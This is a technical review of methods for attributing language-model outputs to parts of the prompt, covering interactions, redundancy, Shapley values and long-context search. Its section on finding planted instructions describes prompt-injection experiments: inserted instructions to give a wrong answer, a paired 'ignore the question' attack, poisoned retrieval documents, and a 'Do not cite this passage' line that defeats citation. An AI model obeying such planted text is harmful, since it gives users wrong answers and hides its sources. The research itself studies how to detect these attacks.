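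Tokens interacted less when they were further apart or further from the predicted token. At equal distances, tokens interacted more if they belonged to the same fixed expression. The effect was strongest for idioms such as "close call", whose meanings do not follow from their words. It was weaker for phrases such as "near miss", whose words often occur together but keep their meanings. This suggests that the interactions partly reflect meaning, because frequent co-occurrence alone would not explain the difference.

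The results for grammar are much weaker. Singhvi and colleagues counted the grammatical links separating two words and correlated this number with the interaction, again at equal distances in the text. In GPT-2, all the significant correlations were negative, so words with a closer grammatical relation interacted more. But the correlations ranged only from about −0.05 to −0.09, so grammar is a very poor predictor of which words interact. Singhvi and colleagues nevertheless call the correlation strong in their introduction. In BERT, some correlations were positive and others negative.

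An earlier draft, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reported that BERT relied more on grammar than GPT-2 did, but the published version reported the opposite. The draft cut the text to 50 tokens and the published version cut it to 20, which may have contributed to the change. The comparison between the two models' use of grammar should therefore carry little weight. The finding about idioms is more dependable, since it appeared in some form in both versions.

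### Why both sides can be right

Cohen-Wang et al. found that linear surrogates are often faithful, while Kang et al. and Butler et al. found that they miss much of the model's behavior. Several differences between the experiments help explain the disagreement.

One possible explanation is the size of the elements. Many strong interactions are between nearby words, as in an idiom or a double negative, and dividing the text into sentences puts most of these inside a single element. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to individual words in DROP passages, its LDS was lower than for sentences. They suggest that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, or that each statement depends on more of them. Element size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because single scores left about half of the variation unexplained even for sentences in HotpotQA, which Cohen-Wang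 and colleagues also used.

The choice of measure probably matters more. ContextCite's high LDS on HotpotQA means it ordered the ablations well, and the example with probabilities from 0.01 to 0.90 shows that this can happen even when there is a strong interaction. One of LDS and R² can therefore be high and the other low on the same dataset without contradiction.

Whether two sentences appear to interact also depends on the scale of the value function. Suppose an answer has probability 0.1, and each of two sentences multiplies its odds by nine. Either sentence alone raises the probability to 0.5, and both together raise it to 0.9. In logits, which ContextCite uses, the effects add up exactly. In log-probability, the pairwise difference is about −1.0, which indicates redundancy.

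The logit and the log-probability are nearly equal for very unlikely outputs, so the choice between them matters mainly when the model is confident. The model was plausibly confident in its answers in the SPEX experiments, because the prompts asked for answers as short as possible. Measuring log-perplexity per token makes no further difference, since the length of the recorded answer is fixed. The choice of scale cannot explain the sentiment results, because Kang and colleagues used the classifier's logit there.

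The task may matter most. If one sentence contains the answer to a question, a linear surrogate can be nearly perfect. HotpotQA questions usually need facts from more than one document, and a model that has only one of the facts may do little better than one that has none. A news summary probably falls in between, since each of its statements may draw on one or two sentences, and news articles often repeat their main points.

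Estimating interactions also takes many more model runs than estimating single scores. For a context of 100 sentences, ContextCite can give useful scores after 32 runs, while ProxySPEX used about 1,300 to 5,300, depending on the setting. It is therefore reasonable to fit single scores first. If their R² on a few held-out ablations is low, the user can decide whether the interactions are worth another thousand runs.

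### Is randomly masked text too strange?

All these surrogates learn from prompts that no user would write. Removing half of the words at random leaves broken sentences, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it processed the original prompt. Some interactions might be artefacts of the masking. For instance, the words of an ordinary phrase could seem to interact because the phrase becomes unreadable when one of them is missing.

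Ablating whole sentences can cause trouble too, because it can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context which says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

One remedy is to remove units that could really be absent, such as retrieved documents or optional instructions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) does this with five components of an agent's instructions and tools, testing all 32 combinations, each of which somebody could actually use. In 183 cases, a component helped more when more of the others were present, so interactions also occur without damaged text. The paper therefore warns against choosing components one at a time.

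Researchers have also tried different ways of hiding text. Kang et al. and Butler et al. replaced it with a placeholder for unknown words, which signals to the model that something is missing but fills the prompt with unusual symbols. *Tokengeist* leaves the text in the prompt but blocks the model's attention to it, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. Liaw et al. reduce attention to a token gradually rather than all at once. They note that there is no consensus on how to do this, and that some implementations would not satisfy the assumptions behind their guarantee. None of these methods solves the problem with "he", because the text identifying the person is still hidden.

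Another option is to change how masks are sampled. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to masks that remove almost nothing or almost everything. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the methods by removing a few sentences from a full prompt, uniform sampling found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP did. Learning from nearly intact prompts might have helped KernelSHAP in this test, but the nearly empty prompts may have cancelled out the benefit.

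That test also makes the objection as a whole somewhat less worrying. Removal experiments start from the full prompt, so they show whether a surrogate trained on half-empty prompts has learned anything about realistic ones. ContextCite does well on them, and ProxySPEX does better than the lasso, which suggests that at least some interactions are real. The synonym test in the trolley puzzle is even stronger evidence, because the altered prompt was ordinary English. It would be good practice to confirm any important interaction with a natural rewrite of the prompt.

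The objection remains serious for R² itself, because the gap between single scores and interactions could be larger or smaller on nearly complete prompts.

### Results on newer models

The main comparisons used models from 2024 or earlier, mostly small ones. For the question-answering tasks, Butler and colleagues name two Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text but Llama-3.2-3B in the appendix, so it is unclear which models they used. The only commercial model in these experiments is GPT-4o mini, on a single puzzle. Commercial models may be scarce partly because the methods need the probability of a given text, which commercial services often do not provide.

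Two papers from 2026 also support SPEX's assumption that interactions are sparse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that a few interactions were large and the vast majority were close to zero, across several language models and datasets. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced a model's outputs on every possible mask with little error. Reproducing these outputs is a weaker test than predicting new ones, because computing all the interactions requires the outputs on all the masks, leaving none to predict. This computation is also feasible only for a small number of elements.

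Larger models may behave differently. In *More Is Not Always Better*, the pattern of interference among the five components reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. A more capable model might combine facts more reliably, which would strengthen synergies, or it might already know more of the facts, which would make the context less important. Comparing single scores and interactions on a current model, with the same masks and both R² and LDS, would show which of these effects is larger.

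## Tests where the right answer is known

A surrogate can predict the results of masking well and still identify the wrong group of passages. To check the group, an experimenter must know beforehand which passages belong together. Human labels can provide this information for questions that need several facts. Experimenters can also create the dependence themselves by training a model on a rule, copying a document, or teaching the model a fact that the prompt also states.

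### Questions that need several passages

HotpotQA comes with labels for the sentences a reader needs to answer each question. Kang and colleagues used them to check the groups that SPEX returns. For each question they took the ten largest interactions ($r=10$) and averaged the share of labelled sentences in each group:

$$\mathrm{Recovery}@r=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{|S^*\cap S_i|}{|S_i|},$$

where $S^*$ is the set of labelled sentences and $S_i$ is the group with the $i$-th largest interaction. No question needed more than three sentences, so they compared SPEX with third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap. SPEX had the highest rate at every number of training masks, and it came close to its best rate with few masks.

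This measure gives little weight to whether a method finds the complete group. When three sentences are labelled, any one of them alone scores 1, the same as all three together. The best possible list of ten third-order interactions then scores 0.90, and a list with the three single sentences and the three pairs, but not the triple, can still score 0.87. The test also left out single-score methods, which might rank the same sentences first. It therefore supports SPEX over other interaction methods, but provides little evidence on whether interactions are better than single scores.

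One example with a context of 128 sentences gives more direct evidence. The largest third-order interaction that SPEX found in it consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. A context of that length has 341,376 possible triples, so the match is very unlikely to be chance. The other third-order methods needed too much computation to run. But a single example does not show how often SPEX succeeds on contexts this long.

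Labels also show what a reader needs to answer the question, which may differ from what the model used, and a better measure would not fix this. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, so the model may have learned one of the facts in training. It may also guess from one sentence, such as when only one person in the context fits the question. If its answer is wrong, the labelled sentences may have had little to do with it. In these cases a correct attribution would disagree with the labels. Close agreement is therefore good evidence for a method, but poor agreement could result from a flaw in the method or a shortcut by the model.

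### Models trained on a known rule

Training a model on a rule removes much of this doubt. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to distinguish strings that follow a grammar from strings with one error, until the networks made no mistakes on the training or test strings. They argue that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by using the grammar itself, so the experimenter knows which symbols it must combine. They report results for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time.

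In one of Jumelet and Zuidema's languages, strings consist of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". Each bracket should interact most strongly with its partner. For every bracket, they ranked its interactions with all the others and recorded the partner's position, from 0 for last to 1 for first. Random scores would average about 0.5. The table shows the average for three ways of scoring a pair and four ways of replacing the removed brackets. The joint drop is the fall in output when both brackets are removed.

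| Replacement for removed brackets | Joint drop | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An all-zero input | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Brackets sampled without regard to the rest of the string | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Brackets sampled to fit the rest of the string | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same bracket of the other type | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Shapley interaction went from near chance to perfect without any change to the index or the network. The last row works so well because changing both brackets of a matching pair from round to square leaves the string correct, but changing only one breaks it. With the other brackets in place, the pairwise difference is therefore $1-0-0+1=2$. An all-zero input has no meaning in the grammar, and none appeared in the network's training data.

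The choice of replacement can matter more than the choice of index, which is a concern for attribution on prompts because many experiments there replace words with a placeholder. The closest equivalent of the bracket swap is to replace a fact with another of the same kind, such as one date with another, everywhere it has to match.

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa, an older language model, on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They did not know the right answer here, so they checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically. The best combination scored 0.76. The Shapley interaction scored highest, at 0.75, with the all-zero input, which had been the worst choice for brackets. Success on brackets therefore did not predict which method would work on English, although the model may also rely on grammar less than they assumed.

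### Planted copies

Experimenters can keep some of this control with ordinary text by planting copies in it. Sengupta and colleagues did this in February 2026 to test RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation). RISE scores a context element $C_i$ by the information it gives about the output $\hat T$ when all the other elements are known:

$$\Delta_i=I(C_i;\hat T\mid C_{\setminus i}),\qquad \mathrm{RISE}(C_i)=\frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j\Delta_j}.$$

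The quantity $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much $C_i$ improves prediction of the output, averaged over a collection of prompts. Dividing by the total makes the scores add up to 1.

The paper's corollary states that two exact duplicates both score zero. In the café example, two people say to turn left and a third says to turn right, so RISE cannot credit the first speaker. Dividing by the total makes this worse, because if the third speaker's advice has even a tiny effect on the chance of a left turn, that effect is the only nonzero term. RISE then gives all the credit for the left turn to the person who said to turn right.

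The paper also states that adding a redundant element leaves every original score unchanged, but this cannot be true of exact copies. If someone adds a copy of the only useful passage in a prompt, the corollary requires the original passage's score to fall to zero.

An extension in the appendix addresses this by scoring a group of elements together. Two copies then get credit for all the information they carry, although each gets none when scored alone. This works like joint ablation and requires the analyst to find the copies first.

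Sengupta and colleagues ran GPT-2 on questions about Wikipedia passages. They duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of the prompt and counted only cases where the output stayed the same. In those cases, a good method should keep its ranking and not split credit among copies.

| Method | Rank stability | Overlap of top five | Splitting among copies (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
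| Removal of one element | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

RISE had the least stable rankings and split credit more than attention did, yet Sengupta and colleagues describe it as the method that best suppresses redundancy. They take its instability as a sign that it moves credit away from copies, but a method that only added noise would also be unstable. Another table in their paper gives RISE much better values, with splitting of 0.06 to 0.10 and stability of 0.69 to 0.74, and they do not explain the difference.

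A second test on 30 examples compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked elements. RISE and leave-one-out had the same average gap between these effects (3.79), the same standard deviation (5.48), and the same splitting score to four decimal places. Either the two methods behaved identically or the experiment computed them in the same way, so this test shows no advantage for RISE.

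In one example, leave-one-out gave the user's question 92% of the credit, while a lighter version of RISE gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues see this as a strength of RISE, because removing the question disrupts the answer whatever the passages say. But by RISE's own definition, the question should have a high score, because a reader usually can't work it out from the passages.

### Copies and documents that agree

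Retrieved documents more often state the same fact in different words than copy each other exactly. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, August 2026) compared the two cases using questions about fictional events, which a model cannot answer from memory. Without documents, the models were right at most 4% of the time.

For each of 1,900 questions, the researchers gave the model up to five documents. These were exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents from different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia article. GPT-4o had been able to answer the question from each original document alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

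| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

Adding copies and paraphrases hardly changed accuracy, while adding documents from other genres raised it by 11 to 24 percentage points. Ross and colleagues checked whether the added documents helped only because they contained the exact words of the answer. On 252 questions where no document contained those words, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with documents from five genres.

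The paper concludes that the variety of genres itself causes the gain, but its figures suggest that the gain could come simply from the encyclopedia article included in every set of five genres. Encyclopedia articles were the easiest documents for the models to use. With only an encyclopedia article, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 84.6% of the time and Gemma 82.4%. Gemma's figure is higher than its result with all five genres. These figures come from a different selection of questions, so the comparison is rough. Giving every question its encyclopedia article alone would be a fairer test of whether variety helps.

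The study measured answers rather than attribution scores, but its averages are enough to calculate some scores. The table below uses the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy as the value function, which is 0.021 with no documents and 0.726 with one. The second row assumes that the model would be as accurate on average with only the second document as with only the first, which is reasonable because the study balanced the genres.

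| Two documents in the prompt | Accuracy with both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.719 | −0.01 | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| Different genres | 0.808 | 0.08 | 0.39 | −0.62 |

The scores for the copies follow the pattern for two elements when either one is enough on its own. Documents from different genres also overlap heavily, but removing one of them lowers accuracy somewhat. An analyst can therefore treat exact copies as one element with little loss, but merging all documents that state the same fact would hide differences in how much each one helps.

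Duplicate passages may matter more when documents disagree. Ross and colleagues cite a study of contradictory sources in which repeating one source word for word swayed models as strongly as agreement among several sources did. They also cite an experiment in which duplicating a passage left accuracy unchanged but shifted the attribution.

### Facts the model has already learned

Since a fact in the model's weights acts like another copy of a passage, learning it should change the passage's score. Trinh and colleagues measured this change in a July 2026 study, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each came with six passages, three from the training text and three from text kept out of training. The training worked, raising accuracy without any passages from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

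They then used four methods to attribute the model's answers before and after training. Three of the methods measure changes in the probability of the response: ContextCite, AttriBoT (a fast approximation of leave-one-out) and TracLLM (a search method for long contexts). Their scores shifted lower after training, as one would expect if the model relied less on the prompt. Scores from TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context, changed only slightly.

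The order of the passages changed too. Trinh and colleagues compared the two rankings with rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top places:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-\rho)\sum_{d\ge1}\rho^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d},$$

where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ passages in each ranking and $\rho=0.5$. Across the three models and four methods, the overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about a third, so some methods ranked the passages after training almost as if they had never ranked them before. It is harder to say how much of this came from the learned facts. Training changes a model in other ways, and a comparison with a model trained on unrelated text would have helped to separate the causes.

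Trinh and colleagues think a faithful ranking should stay the same after training. But a change in ranking or a near-zero score can be correct if the model no longer needs the passage.

The near-chance results on identifying new passages also need careful interpretation, because the labels record where each passage came from, not whether the model used it. A new passage that adds nothing to the answer should get a low score, but the test counts this as an error because its rule treats a low score as a sign that the model already knew the content. The adapted methods also used only the trained model. A passage that scores high before training and low afterwards is a much better candidate for learned knowledge, but finding one requires scores from the model before training as well.

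The study also contains a measure of interaction, though Trinh and colleagues do not present it as one. On the models before training, they kept only the top-ranked passages and then removed only those passages. Set accuracy without context to 0 and accuracy with full context to 1. If the top passages alone reach $U$, and removing them loses $R$, then the pairwise difference between the top passages and the rest is

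$$1-U-(1-R)+0=R-U.$$

For Qwen3-32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest recovered the full benefit of the context ($U=1.00$), but removing them lost only 44% of it ($R=0.44$). The other three passages could therefore replace much of what the top three provided ($R-U=-0.56$). On the two Qwen models, $R-U$ was negative for every method and every number of top passages. Trinh and colleagues average $U$ and $R$, which hides this overlap. A method can get a low average because the passages are redundant, even if it ranked them well.

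### Dividing credit among retrieved documents

When a search engine generates an answer from several websites, its operator may want to pay each site for its contribution. That requires one number per document, and Shapley values are a natural choice because they add up to the total contribution. Dividing the credit is difficult, though, because retrieved documents rarely contribute independently.

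*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) estimates Shapley values by running the model on different subsets of the documents. It uses a version of KernelSHAP without the step that assumes independent inputs, because retrieved documents often overlap. For $n$ documents, it tests at most $10n$ subsets, which covers every subset of five documents but only 100 of the 1,024 subsets of ten.

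The problem remains even when the calculation drops that assumption. Randl and colleagues count a document as used if its share of the positive credit exceeds $1.5/n$, or 0.3 for five documents. If four of the five state the same fact and any one of them is enough to produce the answer, each gets a share of 0.25, so by this rule the model used none of them. Their measure of agreement between the search system's ranking and the model's use of documents is then undefined, because it divides by the number of used documents.

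Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, avoid rerunning the model on subsets. A language model breaks the answer into key points and scores how well each document $i$ supports each point $j$, giving $v_{ij}$. The value of a set $I$ of documents is the best support it offers for each point, added up with weights $w_j$:

$$U(I)=\sum_j w_j\max_{i\in I}v_{ij}.$$

Computing the Shapley values then requires only sorting and arithmetic. Suppose three documents support a point with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The first 0.3 is split equally among all three, the next 0.3 is split equally between the two with the higher scores, and the last 0.3 goes to the one with the highest score. The Shapley values are therefore 0.10, 0.25 and 0.55, which add up to the highest score, 0.9.

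Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three datasets, with six documents per question and new human labels for relevance. On MuSiQue, a set of two-step questions, the overlap between the top-ranked documents and the labelled ones was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed for exact Shapley values, and KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

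The exact values are an imperfect reference because they depend on a language model's grades for complete answers. In one case the grader gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers with the same meaning. On HotpotQA and the third dataset, MS MARCO, MaxShapley matched the human labels better than the exact values did.

The formula makes these savings possible by ruling out synergy. For a single key point, the pairwise difference between documents $i$ and $k$, with a set $T$ of others present, is

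$$-\max\Bigl\{0,\ \min(v_i,v_k)-\max_{l\in T}v_l\Bigr\},$$

taking the last maximum as 0 if $T$ is empty. This is never positive. Documents can overlap on a point, or they can support separate points and have their contributions added, but two documents can never establish a point together that neither supports alone.

MaxShapley can misattribute credit on the birthplace prompt, in which A names the author and B and C both give the birthplace. If the answer's only key point is the city of birth, a grader would probably give B and C full support and A none. MaxShapley would then split the credit equally between B and C, although the Shapley values for the model's actual behaviour are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. If the grader also lists the author's identity as a key point, with equal weight, A gets 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The credit therefore depends on how a language model divides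 the answer into key points.

The test checks only whether the relevant documents come first, so a method can pass without showing that they work together. MaxShapley can therefore do well on questions that need several documents, even though it allows no synergy between them. Computing exact Shapley values for six documents already requires results for all 64 combinations, and those results also give every interaction without another model call. Comparing these interactions with MaxShapley's, which are zero or negative, would show how often the assumption of no synergy fails.

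MaxShapley also measures support rather than cause, because it doesn't measure how the answer changes when a document is removed. A site can earn credit for a page that agrees with the answer even if the page had no effect on the answer. This may be acceptable for payments, which can reasonably reward useful evidence, but the scores are unsuitable for finding what caused an error.

Overlapping documents also create a problem for payments. If two publishers each supply one document that fully supports a point, each gets half of the credit. If one of them adds three copies of its document, it gets four fifths, because it now supplies four of the five documents. Patel and colleagues describe a variant that rewards corroboration, in which $t$ equally good documents are together worth $1+\lambda(t-1)$. At $\lambda=0.5$, the three copies would raise that publisher's payment from 0.75 to 2.4. Patel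 and colleagues recommend removing copies or capping the reward in this variant, but the standard version also needs copies removed.

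## Experiments on long contexts

### The cost of 1,000 elements

Suppose an analyst splits a prompt of 100,000 tokens into 1,000 elements of 100 tokens each. A random mask that keeps each element with probability one half leaves about 50,000 tokens for the model to process in each call. ContextCite can give useful scores after 32 ablations, or 1.6 million tokens in this example. SPEX uses about 38,300 calls, or 1.9 billion tokens, and ProxySPEX uses 20,000 to 80,000 calls, or 1 to 4 billion tokens. At 10,000 tokens a second, ContextCite would take under three minutes and SPEX would take a little over two days.

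The tenfold reduction that Butler and colleagues report for ProxySPEX does not hold at this length. Going from 100 to 1,000 elements multiplies ProxySPEX's calls by 15 but SPEX's by only 1.5. Each call is also ten times as long, so ProxySPEX reads 150 times as many tokens. The call counts for both methods are extrapolations for long documents, because both were tested on much shorter texts.

These runs all cover parts of the same document, but a language model can reuse work from an earlier run only up to the first element where the two inputs differ, because its internal state at each token depends on every token before it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, calculate that this caching saves about half of the work in leave-one-out, where the text before the removed element stays the same. It saves almost nothing for random masks, because two such masks agree on any given element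 half of the time and so usually differ within the first few elements. Even if an analyst stored the work from 80,000 masks, a new mask would typically match the closest of them for only about the first 16 of 1,000 elements.

### Searching groups of text

If only a few passages matter, an analyst can test large blocks of text first and look inside only the promising ones. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to search the context. The user chooses $K$, the number of passages to return. TracLLM halves the context repeatedly until it has more than $K$ groups, then scores each group, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring ones and splits each of those in two. It repeats the scoring, selection and splitting until every remaining group is a single passage.

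For 1,000 passages and $K=5$, TracLLM's search starts with eight groups of 125 and takes eight rounds. Estimating the groups' Shapley values from 20 random orders per round takes 1,560 runs in total. The later runs are short because TracLLM drops discarded text from the prompt. Together, the runs process about 23 million tokens, compared with 1 billion for estimating every passage's Shapley value directly from 20 orders. The same calculation for 400 passages gives a ratio of about 17, close to the 18 that Wang and colleagues measured on a context of 40,000 words.

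Whether the pruning keeps a joint cause depends on how the search scores a group. Suppose the context has eight passages, and the output appears only if passages 2 and 7 are both present. With $K=2$, the search starts with the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}. If it runs the model on each group alone, every group scores zero, because no group contains both passages. The search must then choose two groups arbitrarily, and only one of the six possible pairs contains both passages.

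Shapley values avoid this. The groups {1, 2} and {7, 8} each complete the output when added after the other, so each scores 1/2, while the middle groups score 0. The search keeps the right groups, splits them and finds passages 2 and 7. Leave-one-out would also work here, but it would fail if passages 2 and 7 were duplicates. Scoring each group alone would find duplicates but miss passages that only produce the output together. The Shapley value scores both kinds of passage alike, which is a weakness in an explanation but an advantage in pruning, where both should be kept.

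Wang and colleagues prove that a search with exact Shapley values always returns every relevant passage in both situations, as long as $K$ is at least the number of relevant passages. With $K=1$, the example search keeps only one half of the context, which separates passages 2 and 7, and every later score is zero.

The proof does not cover mixtures of synergy and redundancy. In the birthplace prompt, A names the author, and B and C both give the birthplace. If A and C fall into the same group, that group produces the answer by itself, and B's group has a Shapley value of zero. The search can then discard B and fail to detect that B and C are redundant.

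TracLLM also changes the Shapley values to make important passages stand out. It averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions across the random orders. With 20 orders, this raises each passage's score from 1/2 to nearly 1 when two passages are both necessary, and from 1/5 to about 0.8 when five passages are duplicates. On one dataset, this change raised the precision of the Shapley search from 0.78 to 0.90. TracLLM then runs two more searches, one with leave-one-out and one that scores each group alone, and gives each passage its highest score from the three searches. These scores are good for ranking passages, but they no longer divide the effect among the passages.

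### Finding planted instructions

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on 100 long documents from each of three collections: Wikipedia paragraphs with multi-step questions (MuSiQue), stories (NarrativeQA) and meeting transcripts (QMSum). Average document length ranged from about 11,000 to 18,000 words across the collections. They wrote an instruction to give a particular wrong answer and inserted it at five random places in each document. They split the text into 100-word passages. In a second set of tests, they added five false documents per question to a search database and gave the model 50 retrieved documents.

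Each method selected the five passages it rated most responsible for a wrong answer. The table shows precision (the share of selected passages that contained planted text) and the time per answer with Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite with 500 ablations, far more than usual, to bring its computation time close to TracLLM's.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | HotpotQA, false documents |
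|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 (192 s) | 0.21 (464 s) | 0.27 (27 s) |
| ContextCite | 0.72 (411 s) | 0.78 (648 s) | 0.74 (170 s) |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 (4 s) | 0.95 (5 s) | 0.77 (2 s) |
| TracLLM | 0.94 (404 s) | 0.96 (645 s) | 0.80 (135 s) |

Leave-one-out does badly because four copies of the instruction remain when it removes one. ContextCite probably has a milder form of the same problem. A random mask removes all five copies only one time in 32, so the instruction is completely absent in only about 16 of the 500 ablations.

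The third row matters most for judging TracLLM. Running the model on each passage alone was almost as accurate as TracLLM and took about a hundredth of the time. Each planted text could produce the wrong answer by itself, so a method could do well on this test by coping with duplicates, without considering combinations. TracLLM had a clearer advantage when the document contained only one planted instruction, finding 93% of the affected passages, compared with 84% for scoring each passage alone.

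Another experiment planted two texts that had to work together. One stated that Bob's favourite phrase is "No idea", and the other told the model to ignore the question and output Bob's favourite phrase. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini because it was better than Llama-3.1-8B at combining texts. The pair succeeded 65% of the time. TracLLM found 95% of the planted passages, while scoring each passage on its own found 14%. For a similar pair of false documents, the figures were 91% and 36%.

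This is good evidence that the group search can find two passages that act in synergy, but weaker evidence that TracLLM is needed to find them, because the experiment compared it only with the method that is bound to fail. When two passages are both necessary, leave-one-out attributes the full effect to each, and ContextCite should also give both large weights.

TracLLM can also find groups of more than $K$ passages if it is run repeatedly. Wang and colleagues planted ten copies of an instruction, removed the five passages that TracLLM returned and checked whether the answer changed. If it did not, they ran the search again on the remaining passages. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 1% after about two rounds on average. In effect, this procedure is a joint ablation guided by single scores. It handles redundancy without computing any interaction, although the final set may include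 passages that did not need to be removed.

Asking a model to cite its sources takes much less computation than any search, but an attacker can interfere with the citations. GPT-4o identified false documents with a precision of 0.88 on Natural Questions. The precision fell to 0.50 when each false document contained the sentence "Do not cite this passage."

### Using a smaller model

Letting a small model score the passages for a large one also saves computation. AttriBoT does this to approximate the leave-one-out scores of models with 70 or 72 billion parameters. The large model writes the response, and a smaller model from the same family, with as few as 1 billion parameters, measures how much less likely the response becomes without each passage. The small model can also act as a filter, so the large model rescores only the passages that seem important. In tests on HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues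 found that such a filter could discard half of the passages and still keep 90% of the important ones.

AttriBoT can also remove whole paragraphs first, keep those with the largest effects, and then remove their sentences one at a time. For the 1,000-element prompt, leave-one-out processes about 100 million tokens. Testing 100 groups of ten first and keeping the top ten groups reduces this to about 11 million. Combining this search with caching and small models made AttriBoT more than 300 times as fast as plain leave-one-out, and its scores were closer to the large model's leave-one-out scores than those of earlier attribution methods.

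The paragraph search assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' separate effects. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97, which suggests that sentences in the same paragraph rarely interacted strongly in those examples. This correlation doesn't measure interactions between paragraphs, even though HotpotQA questions usually need facts from different documents.

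When an answer requires two facts from different paragraphs, AttriBoT's search keeps both paragraphs, because removing either one has a large effect. When two paragraphs contain the same fact, both score near zero, and AttriBoT can discard both. If it keeps only one, the sentence stating the fact then scores high, because AttriBoT scores sentences in a shortened prompt without the other copy. The evaluation cannot detect either problem, because it treats the large model's leave-one-out scores as correct.

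Filtering with a small model could also miss joint causes. Wang and colleagues needed a stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B for their two-text attack. If a small model fails to combine two facts, its scores may show no joint effect, and the filter could then discard both facts before they are tested on the large model.

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) also uses a small model to narrow the search, but leaves the rest of the prompt in place. It builds on LIME, an older technique that, like ContextCite, fits a linear surrogate to random ablations. The small model first selects important paragraphs, then important sentences within them. The large model then runs with random words missing from only those sentences.

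The experiments on Focus-LIME used yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 as the large models. They measured how far the probability of the original answer fell when the highest-scoring words were deleted. For GPT-4o on contracts, deleting 10 words lowered it by 0.22 on average, and deleting 100 lowered it by 0.75. Deleting the words that plain LIME scored highest, using 1,000 ablations of the whole document, had an effect of exactly 0 at every number of words. The result was the same for LIME on the small model alone, with 10,000 ablations.

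These zeros are surprising, because deleting 100 words from a document should change a probability at least slightly. The experiment may have recorded only whether the answer changed. The general result is still plausible, since 1,000 ablations are too few to fit separate weights for thousands of words. Narrowing the text seems to have produced the whole gain. The results were about the same when the large model did the narrowing, so the small model only reduced the computation needed.

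In the eight-passage example, suppose Focus-LIME selects passage 2 but misses passage 7. If both are necessary, passage 2 still gets a high score because passage 7 stays in the prompt, but if they are duplicates, passage 2 scores zero because passage 7 still supplies the same information. Keeping the rest of the prompt therefore preserves synergies better than deleting it, but lets unselected copies hide the effect of selected passages. Focus-LIME's linear surrogate cannot represent either relationship. With only a few dozen words left to test, however, the analyst could add a term for every pair without needing many more runs.

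### Reading the model's internal signals

An analyst needs to run the model repeatedly only if the analyst ignores its internal computations. When a language model processes a token, its attention weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to find the passages that contributed to an output.

AttnTrace gives the model a random 40% of the passages, followed by the original response, and averages the attention from the response to each token over all layers. A passage's score $e$ is the average for its five tokens with the most attention, since most other tokens add noise. AttnTrace repeats this for $B=30$ random samples $C_1,\dots,C_B$ and gives passage $t$ the score

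$$\alpha_t=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf 1\{t\in C_b\}\;e(C_b,t).$$

For the 1,000-element prompt, this means reading about 1.2 million tokens, less than the 32 ablations of ContextCite.

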